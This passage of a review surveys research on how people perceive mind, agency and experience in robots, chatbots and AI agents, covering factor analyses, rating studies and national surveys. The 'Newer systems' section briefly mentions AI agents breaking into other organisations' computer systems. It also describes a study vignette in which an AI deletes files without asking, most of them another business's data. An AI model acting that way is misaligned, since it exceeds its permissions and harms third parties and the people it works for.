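| What targets can do, 54 | 415 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| What a home robot should do, 60 | 100 | 6 to 13 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| What a home robot should do, 41 | 99 | 5 to 8 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| What targets can do, 42 | 304 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What a robot should do, 42 | 159 | 6 to 8 | 3 | 5 |

Three dimensions is a reasonable reading of most of this table, but Malle didn't arrive at it by a rule alone. In the fourth row, Malle rejected a two-dimensional solution that was also allowed, because it was hard to interpret. In the last row, parallel analysis gave three dimensions that made no sense to Malle, who added more until the result was interpretable. Researchers do this routinely, and a solution that nobody can interpret is of little use. But a researcher's expectations can then affect the number of dimensions, especially in samples as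 small as 100 people answering 60 questions.

Weisman and colleagues kept a factor only if it had an eigenvalue above 1, accounted for more than 5% of the variance before rotation and was the main factor for at least one capacity after rotation. Their third factor met these criteria in all four studies, but narrowly. They reported in 2016 that it accounted for 7% to 9% of the variance before rotation in three of the studies and only about 5% in the repeat of the first, where a slightly stricter rule would have removed it. It is also uncertain how well the three-part structure applies outside the United States. Tzelios and colleagues mention later research in which it fitted American samples better than those from other countries.

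### Which structure fits machines

Hunger is one of the best markers of experience in the 2007 survey, but it is a strange thing to ask about a computer. Takahashi and colleagues distinguish what people know about a machine from the impression it makes on them. Someone who meets a lifelike android might have a vivid impression that it is hungry while knowing that it has no stomach. If asked whether the android can feel hunger, this person will probably say no, and the answer won't reflect that impression.

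To get around this, Takahashi and colleagues also had their 500 Japanese participants rate the seven targets on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm or irrational and rational. They found two main components, which they called emotion and intelligence. These correlated with the components from the 18 capacities at .80 and .75, so people's impressions resembled their more considered judgments. But the adjective ratings still depended partly on biology. The pair "unbiological" and "biological" loaded at −.59 on intelligence, so a target could score higher for intelligence by seeming less biological.

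Asking about hunger can distort the results in two opposite ways. If the targets include both animals and machines, hunger ratings separate the living from the non-living, and any capacity people associate with living things, such as pain or fear, will correlate with them. The resulting dimension partly measures whether something is alive. Weisman and colleagues similarly think their body factor reflects reasoning about biological life. If the only target is a machine, nearly everyone gives hunger the lowest rating, and it drops out of the analysis because its ratings barely vary.

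*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem. In the study, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI rated large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. This is a true analysis across raters because there was only one kind of target. The researchers chose the number of factors with a statistical score that penalises unnecessary ones.

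| Factor | Share of variance | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 26.4% | 1.75 |
| Cognitive | 14.6% | 4.60 |
| Physiological | 4.8% | 1.12 |

An average of 1.12 means that almost everybody chose 1. Ratings that vary so little could hardly produce a strong physiological factor. Chen and colleagues had also replaced six of Weisman and colleagues' items about sensing and feeling, including pain and nausea, with six from Colombatto and Fleming (whose own data gave two factors). Because the third factor is so weak, the number of dimensions for language models is somewhere between two and three.

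The two larger factors aren't quite agency and experience, however. Remembering, reasoning, knowing and doing computations were all in the cognitive group. But having intentions and free will were in the emotional group, along with having thoughts, holding beliefs and being self-aware. Participants seem to have separated the things a chatbot visibly does from the things that would require some kind of inner life. Anyone who expects perceived intentions to rise and fall with perceived reasoning, because both sound like agency, may be wrong about language models. (Three-quarters of the participants had just watched a short video about the models, which could have affected which ratings varied together.)

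Other recent work on AI also tends to support three dimensions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports three dimensions from factor analyses that tested whether related measures, including perceived mind and perceived sentience, were separable. It also warns against equating sentience with experience, a concept that may include assumptions about bodies and evolution. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between users and AI assistants, includes Malle's reality interaction among its categories for coding what speakers imply about each other's minds. Categories fixed in advance are useful for description but can't show whether the structure is right.

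For robots, the best-supported distinction is between feeling and perceiving. Participants in Weisman and colleagues' studies readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, which would count as experience on a broad definition. They denied that it had free will or a sense of right and wrong, which would count as agency. A robot that scores low on experience and middling on agency, as Kismet did in 2007, might therefore get high ratings for some kinds of experience and very low ones for some kinds of agency.

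### Which capacities make people say that a robot has a mind

Another way to compare structures is to test whether the proposed dimensions predict different things. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, combined six of their earlier studies, in which 967 people met a humanoid robot, Ray, or watched it on video. Ray chatted, played games, took tests of social understanding or faced moral choices while a hidden person controlled it. Participants then filled in Malle's 20-item scale and answered a yes-or-no question about whether Ray had a mind, and about half said yes.

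| Dimension | Odds ratio for saying that Ray has a mind |
|---|---|
| Affective capacity | 1.76 |
| Reality interaction | 1.40 |
| Social-moral capacity | 1.08 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 1.76 means each extra point on the seven-point affect scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, with the other two scores held constant. For someone with a 50% chance of answering yes, one more point of affect would raise that chance to 64%, and one more point of reality interaction would raise it to 58%.

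Perceived feeling predicted the answer much better than perceived moral reasoning did, which would be hard to explain if people placed robots on a single scale of mind. This favours keeping feeling separate. There is less support for splitting agency in two, because 1.40 and 1.08 are not far apart, and reality interaction was a significant predictor in only one of the six studies taken alone, compared with five for affect.

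The direction of cause is unclear. Koban and Banks note that people may quickly decide that Ray has a mind and then rate its feelings higher to match. They also suggest that people already expect robots to sense and move, so they learn little from these abilities but are surprised by a robot that seems to feel. All six studies used the same robot, usually with a human-looking face, so the results may not hold for a text-only chatbot.

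### When two dimensions are enough

Agency and experience work well as a summary when researchers compare many kinds of target and average over many people. Comparing babies, dogs, robots and companies requires at least two dimensions, because a single score can't distinguish something people see as feeling without planning from something they see as planning without feeling. On Tzelios and colleagues' single scale, Siri scored just above a fertilised human egg and just below a virus. These scores don't show whether the students thought Siri could remember, and it would be odd to treat the three as having nearly the same kind of mind.

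Adding a third dimension to a map of beings by agency and experience improves it less than one might expect. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people may use agency and experience to sort beings, and body, heart and mind to think about what goes on inside one of them. The data fit this suggestion fairly well, although nobody has shown that people switch between the two frameworks.

Two dimensions are a poor summary when researchers study how people disagree about a single machine. In such studies, the choice of questions matters more than the number of dimensions. A score for experience that averages hunger, joy and sight would give a security camera's ability to see the same weight as an ability to suffer. Researchers who want to know whether people think a chatbot can suffer can ask directly about pain and pleasure, as Ladak and colleagues did, and leave out hunger and sight.

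Moral judgments can also need the finer distinctions. Suppose a care robot does nothing when an elderly man falls. His family may ask whether the robot saw him fall, whether it understood that he was hurt and whether it could have chosen to help. All three questions are about agency rather than experience, but the family could answer yes to the first and no to the other two. An average agency score would not show which answer led them to blame the robot.

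## Where people place robots, chatbots and self-driving cars

The best data on where people place particular machines come from Ladak and colleagues' rating study, described earlier, which used 26 targets and four measures. The final sample of 975 adults matched the United States population on age, sex and ethnicity, and about 490 of them rated each target. The 14 AI systems were three chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and the mental health app Wysa), the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, AgentGPT, which carries out tasks on its own, the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid robot Sophia, the robot puppy Jennie and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car.

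The table shows the lowest and highest averages among these systems, on the scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, it also gives the lowest average among all 26 targets and the average for an adult human, who scored highest on every measure.

| Measure | Lowest target | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
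| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |

### Comparisons with an ant and a corporation

Participants saw a little agency in every system. All 14 averaged below an ant by a medium or large margin, and below a corporation by a large one. Five of them (AgentGPT, Sophia, the Tesla, AlphaZero and Cicero) did not differ significantly from a chicken, and Cicero did not differ significantly from a toddler. Participants apparently saw more agency in an ant than in a toddler. This makes some sense because self-control is half of the agency score, and toddlers have little of it. The description of the ant also included building nests, finding food and defending the colony, which all sound like working towards a goal.

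Experience ratings were lower and closer together. ChatGPT, Siri and AgentGPT did not differ significantly from a rock, and with about 490 people rating each target, the study would usually have detected even a small difference. Replika scored only slightly above ChatGPT, although its description mentioned emotional support and empathy. The one clear exception was Jennie, which responds to touch with lifelike movements and sounds. It scored higher than the rock by a medium-sized margin, but still far below the ant and slightly below the corporation. Some participants were presumably thinking of the corporation's staff, since a corporation has no body that can be hurt.

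The moral ratings were higher than the mental ones. For moral agency, the Roomba scored about the same as a crab, ChatGPT about the same as a cat and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee. Sophia, Replika and Wysa scored above every animal except the chimpanzee. All 14 systems scored far below the corporation. For moral patiency, they all scored below the ant and well below the corporation and a river. The river scored very low on agency and experience, so people can evidently think it wrong to harm something without seeing a mind in it.

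Part of the gap between moral and mental ratings may come from the questions. Even the plate averaged 9.33 for moral agency, though probably few people would blame a plate for anything. The lowest averages for agency and experience were about 4, so the moral scales seem to have a higher baseline.

The four systems with the highest moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla) all have bodies, and Ladak and colleagues suggest that this may matter. But the Roomba also has a body, and it was rated lowest. Some participants may also have been thinking of the owner's loss when they judged how wrong it would be to damage a Tesla, though the researchers concluded from a supplementary analysis that this was unlikely to explain their findings.

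### How ratings of mind predict moral ratings

The researchers then used regression to test whether people who see more mind in a system also give it higher moral ratings. Each coefficient below is the average rise in the moral rating, in points, for a one-point rise in agency or experience with the other held constant. One model covered only the AI systems, and another covered all 26 targets and allowed the coefficients to differ between AI systems and everything else.

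| Predicted rating | Model and targets | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | AI-only model | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Moral agency | Joint model, AI systems | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Moral agency | Joint model, other targets | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Moral patiency | AI-only model | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Moral patiency | Joint model, AI systems | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Moral patiency | Joint model, other targets | 0.13 | 0.43 |

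Among the AI systems, experience predicts moral patiency about twice as strongly as agency does, roughly as the 2007 survey would suggest. Once the model includes agency, experience adds nothing to the prediction of moral agency for people, animals and objects, but it does add something for AI systems. In the AI-only model, experience predicts moral agency almost as strongly as agency does.

Ladak and colleagues take this to suggest that experience, which people think AI lacks, may be especially important when people judge machines morally. Both models support this, but their estimates of how much experience matters for moral agency differ, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.10. It's also unclear why perceived experience and moral agency go together. Perhaps people who rate a chatbot as able to feel pain already think of it as something like a person, and therefore as something that can do wrong.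 A regression can't distinguish this from perceived experience leading directly to blame.

AI systems also get less moral concern than one would expect from their mind ratings. In the joint model, an AI system that scores 30 for agency and 10 for experience would get about 13 points less for moral patiency than a non-AI target with the same scores. The river probably accounts for some of that gap. Each extra point of familiarity with AI went with a small increase of 1.84 points in moral patiency, but familiarity had no significant link with moral agency.

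Among AI systems, perceived agency and experience together account for only 11% of the variance in moral agency and 18% of the variance in moral patiency. The AI-only model predicts a moral agency score of 31.54 for a system that scores zero on both, above the Roomba's actual average.

### Why Cicero scored high on agency and low on moral agency

Cicero had the highest agency rating of the 14 systems, but its moral agency rating was significantly above only those of the Roomba and AlphaZero. This is compatible with the positive coefficient for agency because the regression gives each system its own baseline. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects whether, among people rating the same system, those who see more agency in it also hold it more responsible. It is much weaker evidence about whether systems with high average agency ratings also have high average moral agency ratings.

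Perceived agency would have only a small effect on moral agency. Cicero scored 17.57 points higher than Jennie for agency, which, at 0.28 points of moral agency per point, would raise its moral agency score by about 5 points. The 14 systems spanned 31 points for moral agency, so something other than agency must account for most of the spread.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants considered how much harm each system could do. A Tesla can kill someone, and Replika or Wysa could badly damage a vulnerable user's mental health. The worst Cicero can do is betray an ally in Diplomacy, a game that allows betrayal. The study didn't test this explanation, but AlphaZero, which has the same combination of high agency and low moral agency, fits it well. The researchers also mention that people dislike machines making moral decisions and may judge them more harshly when they do. This would also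 lead people to judge the car more harshly than the board-game player.

The wording of the questions probably adds to the effect, since one is about how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person. Most people can easily picture a car accident, and they may partly be rating how terrible it would be. The Tesla's score of 54.58 is therefore poor evidence that people think the car knows right from wrong. Its description even said that it drives "with human supervision", which should have made it easier to blame the driver instead.

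### Whether people grant AI agency but deny it experience

Participants rated all 14 AI systems higher for agency than for experience. Even Jennie, which had the lowest agency score and the highest experience score of the 14, scored 21.85 for agency and 16.87 for experience. But no system reached 40 for agency, on a scale where an adult scored 94, so these participants denied AI most of the agency they saw in a person, as well as nearly all of the experience. A popular summary of this research, that people grant AI agency but deny it experience, describes the corporation better than the AI systems, since the corporation scored high on agency and low on experience.

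Earlier ratings of robots followed a similar pattern. Jacobs and colleagues had people rate 24 characters, including real and fictional robots. As Ladak and colleagues report, all eight real machines scored below a frog for agency. They scored higher than a human fetus for agency but lower for experience. The Roomba scored lowest for experience, as it did in the later study, and Beam, a robot for video calls, scored lowest for agency. Two humanoids, Sophia and Atlas, scored highest among the real machines.

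Questions about abilities other than planning and self-control can produce much higher ratings. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports a survey of 529 people, who rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not higher than adults. For experience, they rated it lower than everything else except robots. People can rate ChatGPT high for thinking and low for planning and self-control if, for example, they believe it reasons better than a dog but doubt that it wants anything or can control itself.

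*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) suggests some reasons for these doubts. When participants were asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, the most common explanation, given by 39%, was that a chatbot is only programmed code and can't act independently. Another 31% pointed to the people who build and use it, which implies that a chatbot's plans come from them.

One might also object that Ladak and colleagues' participants had only a picture and two sentences to go on, which matters most for unfamiliar machines. *I saw it on YouTube*, a paper on how people make sense of advanced robots like Spot, points out that few people have first-hand experience of them. But talking to a system doesn't necessarily lead to high ratings. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum, and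 had them chat with a Replika companion for 15 minutes. The participants rated AI in general before the chat and the companion after it on capacities from the 2007 survey, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| What participants rated | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general, before the chat | 4.24 | 2.31 |
| The Replika companion, after the chat | 3.92 | 2.29 |

Both agency scores are close to 4, the neutral point, and both experience scores are well below it. Nobody scored AI in general above 4.7 for experience. The companion's rating is particularly low given that some of the participants had just read a description crediting it with "deep mind and emotion". (The two rows describe different targets, so they don't show whether the chat changed anyone's mind.)

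Banks and Li's agency scores look higher than Ladak and colleagues', but the scales aren't equivalent. Someone who slightly disagrees that a machine has an ability chooses 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, which is a third of the way up. The same person might choose 10 out of 100 when asked how much of that ability the machine has. Banks and Li also counted memory and communication as agency, and a chatbot displays both in every conversation.

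### Why the robot of 2007 looked more agentic

In the 2007 survey, the robot Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl for agency. None of the 14 newer systems scored as high as an ant, although most can do far more than Kismet could. The studies used different methods, which could explain this result even if people's opinion of machines hasn't changed.

The 2007 scores were relative, so Kismet could score well above the bottom just by seeming better than characters such as a fetus, a frog and a dead woman at things like planning and remembering. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated each target on a scale with fixed ends, so a robot could score higher than a rock, a plate and a hard drive and still get only 25.

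The two studies also measured agency by different capacities. The 2007 study included memory, communication and recognising emotions, and its respondents had just read about Kismet's social signals. The newer study kept only planning and self-control, which are good markers of agency in general but leave out the abilities people would most easily credit to a sociable robot.

The 2007 scoring also happened to favour a robot. The capacities on the two dimensions mostly rose and fell together, so varimax rotation could make the scores uncorrelated only by subtracting some capacities from the agency score. Applying the standard formula for component scores to the published loadings gives agency weights of about +0.31 for self-control, −0.25 for hunger, −0.17 for fear and −0.12 for pain.

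With these weights, a character's agency score rose by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation its hunger rating fell below the average. Respondents who thought Kismet couldn't feel hunger, fear or pain therefore raised its agency score, whatever they thought of its ability to plan. Ladak and colleagues averaged two ratings to measure agency, so denying that a machine could feel pain did not raise its score.

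### Newer systems

The systems in Ladak and colleagues' study are much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The nearest equivalent was AgentGPT, which participants read could "achieve complex goals by breaking down instructions into subtasks". They rated it slightly higher than ChatGPT for agency. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. People who have heard about such incidents, or who have given an agent a long task, may well see more agency in it. But participants rated AgentGPT's agency about the same as a chicken's, even though its description implied a good deal of independence.

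Ratings of these newer agents are scarce. The closest available are from a study of legal fault by Nguyen and colleagues. At the end of the study, they asked 199 Americans with university degrees to think of the generative AI systems they use and to answer Ladak and colleagues' four questions about agency and experience. For both pain and pleasure, 66% of them answered 0, attributing no such feeling to these systems.

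An average can hide the other third. If two-thirds of people answer 0 and the rest average 30, the overall average is 10, which looks like a faint impression that everyone shares. Jacobs concludes in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a thesis covering eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024, that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI. That is compatible with very low averages if a minority does most of the attributing.

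The agency questions were less reliable than the experience questions for these systems. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, the two experience questions had a combined reliability of 0.92, which implies that answers about pain and pleasure correlated at about 0.85. The two agency questions had a reliability of only 0.60, which implies that answers about planning and self-control correlated at about 0.43. Ladak and colleagues' agency questions had a reliability of 0.83, but their targets ranged from rocks to adults, and a wider range of targets tends to raise reliability.

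People could easily rate an AI agent's planning and self-control very differently. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' stories, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. The system finds that the server is full, decides which files no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted data belongs to another business. A reader might give that system 80 for planning and 10 for self-control. Its agency score would be 45, the same as for a system rated 45 on both.

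## How attributions change with use and over time

People may see more mind in a chatbot after first using it than before, heavy users may see more than light users, and the public may see more than it did five years ago. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. If people who already suspect that chatbots have feelings enjoy talking to them more, heavy users will give higher ratings of mind even if talking to chatbots never changes anyone's opinion. If a famous new chatbot raises everyone's rating by ten points, public opinion will have changed, but the gap between heavy and light users will stay the same.

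### What a demonstration does

The best evidence on how attributions change with use comes from *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026), which reports four experiments with ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers, and others used the chatbot themselves. One of the researchers describes the results in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026). According to that article, even a brief demonstration raised perceived agency, while perceived experience rose only in some cases. The article does not give the size of these changes.

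Ordinary learning partly explains why perceived agency changed more readily than perceived experience. Someone who watches a chatbot write a decent poem learns what it can do, and should rate its agency higher if they had underestimated it. A poem about grief is much weaker evidence that the chatbot feels grief, because a program trained on human writing could produce the poem whether or not it felt grief.

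Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than using the chatbot did. The researcher attributes this to many participants typing in plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and so seeing little of the humour or creativity in the chosen examples. If this is right, the experiments partly measured how good the examples were. People who use a chatbot mainly for routine tasks, such as converting recipes, might go months without seeing anything that suggests a mind.

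Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. If people see a series of impressive answers and are then asked to rate how much mind the chatbot has, some will assume that their ratings are supposed to go up. This might explain a general rise, but it doesn't easily explain why agency ratings rose more consistently than experience ratings. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since people are usually no longer surprised by a chatbot after many conversations.

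### How chatbots change people's view of their own minds

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and how far such abilities are unique to humans, before and after reading a language model's responses. According to a summary of the same title by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, the 133 participants were 40 years old on average and read ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions.

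Afterwards, people rated their own agency and experience higher, but they were less inclined to see either as uniquely human. pilyoung suggests that people protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves, but can't do this as easily when they think about humanity as a whole. A simpler explanation is that people need something to compare themselves with. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answers may notice how much richer their own mental life is and raise their rating from, say, 85 to 90 without feeling threatened.

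The fall in uniqueness is indirect evidence about how people see machines. If fewer people think that feeling is unique to humans after reading ChatGPT's answers, those who changed their minds may have begun to see some feeling in ChatGPT, or they may just have remembered that animals such as dogs have feelings.

The rise in self-ratings also affects whether a study detects change. Suppose a demonstration moves a chatbot from 10 to 15 on a scale from 0 to 100 and moves the rater's own mind from 85 to 90. Separate ratings would show a five-point rise for the chatbot, but ratings of how much less mind it has than the rater would show no change, because the gap is still 75 points. The 2007 survey used comparisons of this kind, so repeating it today could miss a general rise.

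### Heavy and light users

Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey is the usual source for the claim that people who use chatbots more see more mind in them. They asked 300 US residents, roughly matched to the population on age and gender, whether ChatGPT could be conscious, whether it had other mental capacities such as reasoning, planning and emotion, and how often they used it. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto told Imprint, in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that the researchers had expected the opposite.

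It was reasonable to guess that frequent users would attribute less of a mind to a chatbot, since they see its mistakes and have more chances to learn how it works. But they also have more conversations in which it seems to understand what they mean. The survey suggests that this second influence is stronger, or that something other than use explains the link between frequent use and attributing more of a mind.

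In a University of Waterloo statement, Colombatto says the results show the power of language, because a conversation alone can lead us to see a mind in something very different from us. That may well be true, but the survey can't show it. Nobody had a conversation as part of the study, and the researchers asked about use and consciousness at the same time. People who already see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more because they find it better company. In its statement, the university leaves changes in the same people over time to future research.

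Some personal traits could also produce the link. In the 2026 experiments, people with more prior exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them, but so did people with a stronger general tendency to see human qualities in non-human things. People with this tendency may be quicker both to chat with an AI and to credit it with feelings. Loneliness may be another such trait. Jacobs found that it predicted higher ratings of a language model's experience but not of its agency, and that the strength of this association depended on how much the person had already used such systems. If lonely people both used ChatGPT more and saw more feeling in it, that could produce Colombatto and Fleming's result.

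### A more familiar group that sees less mind

The link between familiarity and perceived mind can reverse when researchers compare groups instead of individuals. One example comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of American adults who took the survey in late 2024. One had 1,099 people from commercial panels that closely matched the census (the Ipsos sample), and the other had 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants.

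| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Say that sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% | 11% |
| Say that they do not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Say that they are possible | 35% | 41% |
| Average mind perception score, out of 100 | 45.61 | 40.62 |

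The Prolific group knew AI much better but attributed less mind to it. They were also more likely to think that sentient AI is possible, so they weren't simply hostile to the idea. They seem to have distinguished more sharply between current AI and possible future AI.

Within the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, as in Colombatto and Fleming's survey. Yet Prolific users, who had more exposure than the Ipsos group, scored about 5 points lower on mind perception, which appears to contradict that pattern. Pauketat and colleagues split the gap into a part that measured differences between the groups can explain and a part that they can't. Based on their greater exposure alone, Prolific users would be expected to score about 1.4 points higher than the Ipsos group. Based on all the measured characteristics, they would be expected to score 2.2 points higher.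 The unexplained difference is therefore about 7 points, more than the observed gap.

So something else about Prolific users lowers their ratings, and the researchers couldn't identify it. The Prolific users were more liberal and less religious than the Ipsos group, among other differences. Much of the research on how people see machines relies on Prolific, as Pauketat and colleagues point out, so those studies may slightly understate how much mind the American public sees in AI.

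### Why one survey finds 17% and another 67%

Colombatto and Fleming found that 67% of their participants attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Yet only 17% of the Ipsos sample said that any sentient AI exists. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported a figure of 18.8% for the year before. The gap between 67% and these lower figures suggests that the two questions measure different things.

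The biggest difference between AIMS and Colombatto and Fleming's study is the threshold for counting someone as attributing a mind to AI. AIMS respondents could answer yes, no or not sure. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1 to 100, and their 67% includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point. As Colombatto explained to Imprint, this covers people who attribute only a little consciousness to ChatGPT as well as people who think it is as conscious as a human. The invented ratings below, for 100 hypothetical people, show how much the threshold affects the result.

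| Rating | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 to 25 | 35 |
| 26 to 50 | 17 |
| 51 to 100 | 15 |

Of these people, 67% see some consciousness in ChatGPT, but only 15% put it in the upper half of the scale. The average would be around 23. Newspapers could describe these results differently depending on which figure they used, and one that used the average might report widespread doubt.

The AIMS answers can be regrouped in the same way. Another 38% of the Ipsos sample were not sure whether sentient AI exists. If everyone who did not answer no is counted as granting some possibility, the 17% rises to 55%, and the Prolific sample's 11% rises to 36%. Most of the gap between the AIMS figure of 17% and Colombatto and Fleming's 67% therefore arises because only the latter includes people who are unsure.

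A low rating is also ambiguous. Someone who chooses 20 might be fairly sure that ChatGPT is dimly aware, or might think there is a one in five chance that it is fully conscious. Others may choose 20 because choosing 1 feels closed-minded.

The surveys' wording also differs. The AIMS question was about sentience, which includes suffering. Colombatto and Fleming asked about consciousness in the sense of having subjective experiences, which someone could attribute to something that never suffers. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* notes that non-experts don't understand this concept as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. (The headline is slightly off, since the sample was of US residents, not ChatGPT users.) The 2007 survey had a similar problem with "consciousness", which loaded almost equally on experience and agency. Some participants may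 have taken the word to mean having feelings, and others keeping track of what is going on.

AIMS asked about any robot or AI that exists, while Colombatto and Fleming asked only about ChatGPT. This difference should have pushed the figures the other way, because anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient should also agree that a sentient AI exists, but someone can believe a sentient AI exists without thinking it is ChatGPT. If the same people were asked a yes-or-no question about ChatGPT alone, fewer than 17% should say yes.

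Sampling explains little of the 50-point gap. With 300 participants, the margin of error on 67% is about 5 points either way, and the two AIMS samples differed by only 6 points on whether sentient AI exists.

The University of Waterloo also quotes Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality", but the data show only that most people wouldn't rule it out. That is a more cautious position, and arguably a sensible one for someone who has never studied the question. The 17% figure is a better estimate of how many Americans believe that sentient AI already exists, and the 67% figure is better evidence of how few are certain that ChatGPT has no experience at all.

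### A question that can't be interpreted

Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) is harder to interpret than the previous two figures because its question groups robots with animals and nature. In May 2026, the polling company asked 1,000 Americans how far they agreed "that non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Of these, 68% agreed at least somewhat, 20% were neutral and 12% disagreed.

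A man who loves his dog and thinks robots are just appliances would probably agree with the statement, since the dog is enough to make it true. His neighbour, who has the same opinions, might disagree because the statement seems to include robots. A third person with those opinions might choose neutral as a compromise. People with the same opinions about dogs and robots can therefore give any answer on the scale.

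Verasight's 68% figure is compatible with almost no Americans thinking that robots have feelings, or with well over half thinking so. The reported margin of error of 3.3 points covers only sampling error, so even a sample of a million would not solve this problem. A rise in the figure next year would not show that more people attribute feelings to robots either, because it could reflect changed views about animals, for example after a popular documentary about octopuses.

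### Public opinion since 2021

AIMS is the most useful of these surveys for tracking public views over time, because the researchers have asked national samples the same questions about current AI more than once. The first wave, in 2021, was before ChatGPT's release, and the second, in April and May 2023, was a few months after it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 items and indices across the two waves. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only nine had changed significantly, including the mind perception index, which rose.

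The index averages ratings of whether current AI can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings. The first two are closer to agency and the last two are experience, so the average can't show which ratings changed. Pauketat and colleagues say the increase was particularly in analytical thinking. This fits the experiments on exposure, in which perceived agency rose more reliably than perceived experience.

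The index also explains why AIMS respondents seem to attribute so much more mind to AI than the people in Ladak and colleagues' rating study. No system in that study could have averaged more than about 28 out of 100 across agency and experience, whereas the AIMS index was above 40 even among Prolific users. But Ladak and colleagues asked about planning and self-control, while AIMS asks about analysis and rationality, which people have associated with computers for decades and can attribute even to a pocket calculator.

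In the AIMS surveys, the share of people who believed that sentient AI already exists fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. That difference is well within sampling error for two surveys of about 1,100 people each. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that this belief was spreading, although a change of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

Small changes between waves are also hard to trust because results can depend on where participants were recruited. In 2024, the Ipsos and Prolific samples differed by 5 points on the mind perception index, although both answered the same questions in the same two months. A team that switched sources between waves could report a 5-point trend even if nobody's views had changed. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends in both of their reports.

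### Whether more capable AI seems to have more mind

People's idea of what "AI" refers to has probably changed as well. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults that February, 29% of Americans named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew did not ask whether AI can think or feel. It also has no earlier figures for which technology comes to mind, but hardly anyone can have been thinking of ChatGPT in 2021. Someone who pictured the Terminator then and pictures a homework helper now might rate "AI" differently without having changed their opinion of either.

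The public has become more familiar with AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44% between 2024 and 2026. If exposure raises perceived mind, the average level of perceived mind should have risen over those years. But about half of adults still don't use chatbots, so any change in their views must come from what they read, watch or hear from other people.

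There is modest evidence that perceived agency rose between 2021 and 2023, mostly in how well people think AI can analyse things. There is no clear evidence that perceived experience rose in the population, although some of the exposure experiments found a rise in individuals. None of these surveys has comparable measurements over time for planning, self-control, pain or pleasure. Ladak and colleagues measured all four, but only once.

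The latest AIMS data are from November and December 2024, so they can't show how people have responded to the much more independent agents of 2026. It's also unclear whether more capable models caused the rise in ratings up to 2023. AIMS respondents reported significantly more exposure to stories about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and the stories alone might have raised their ratings.

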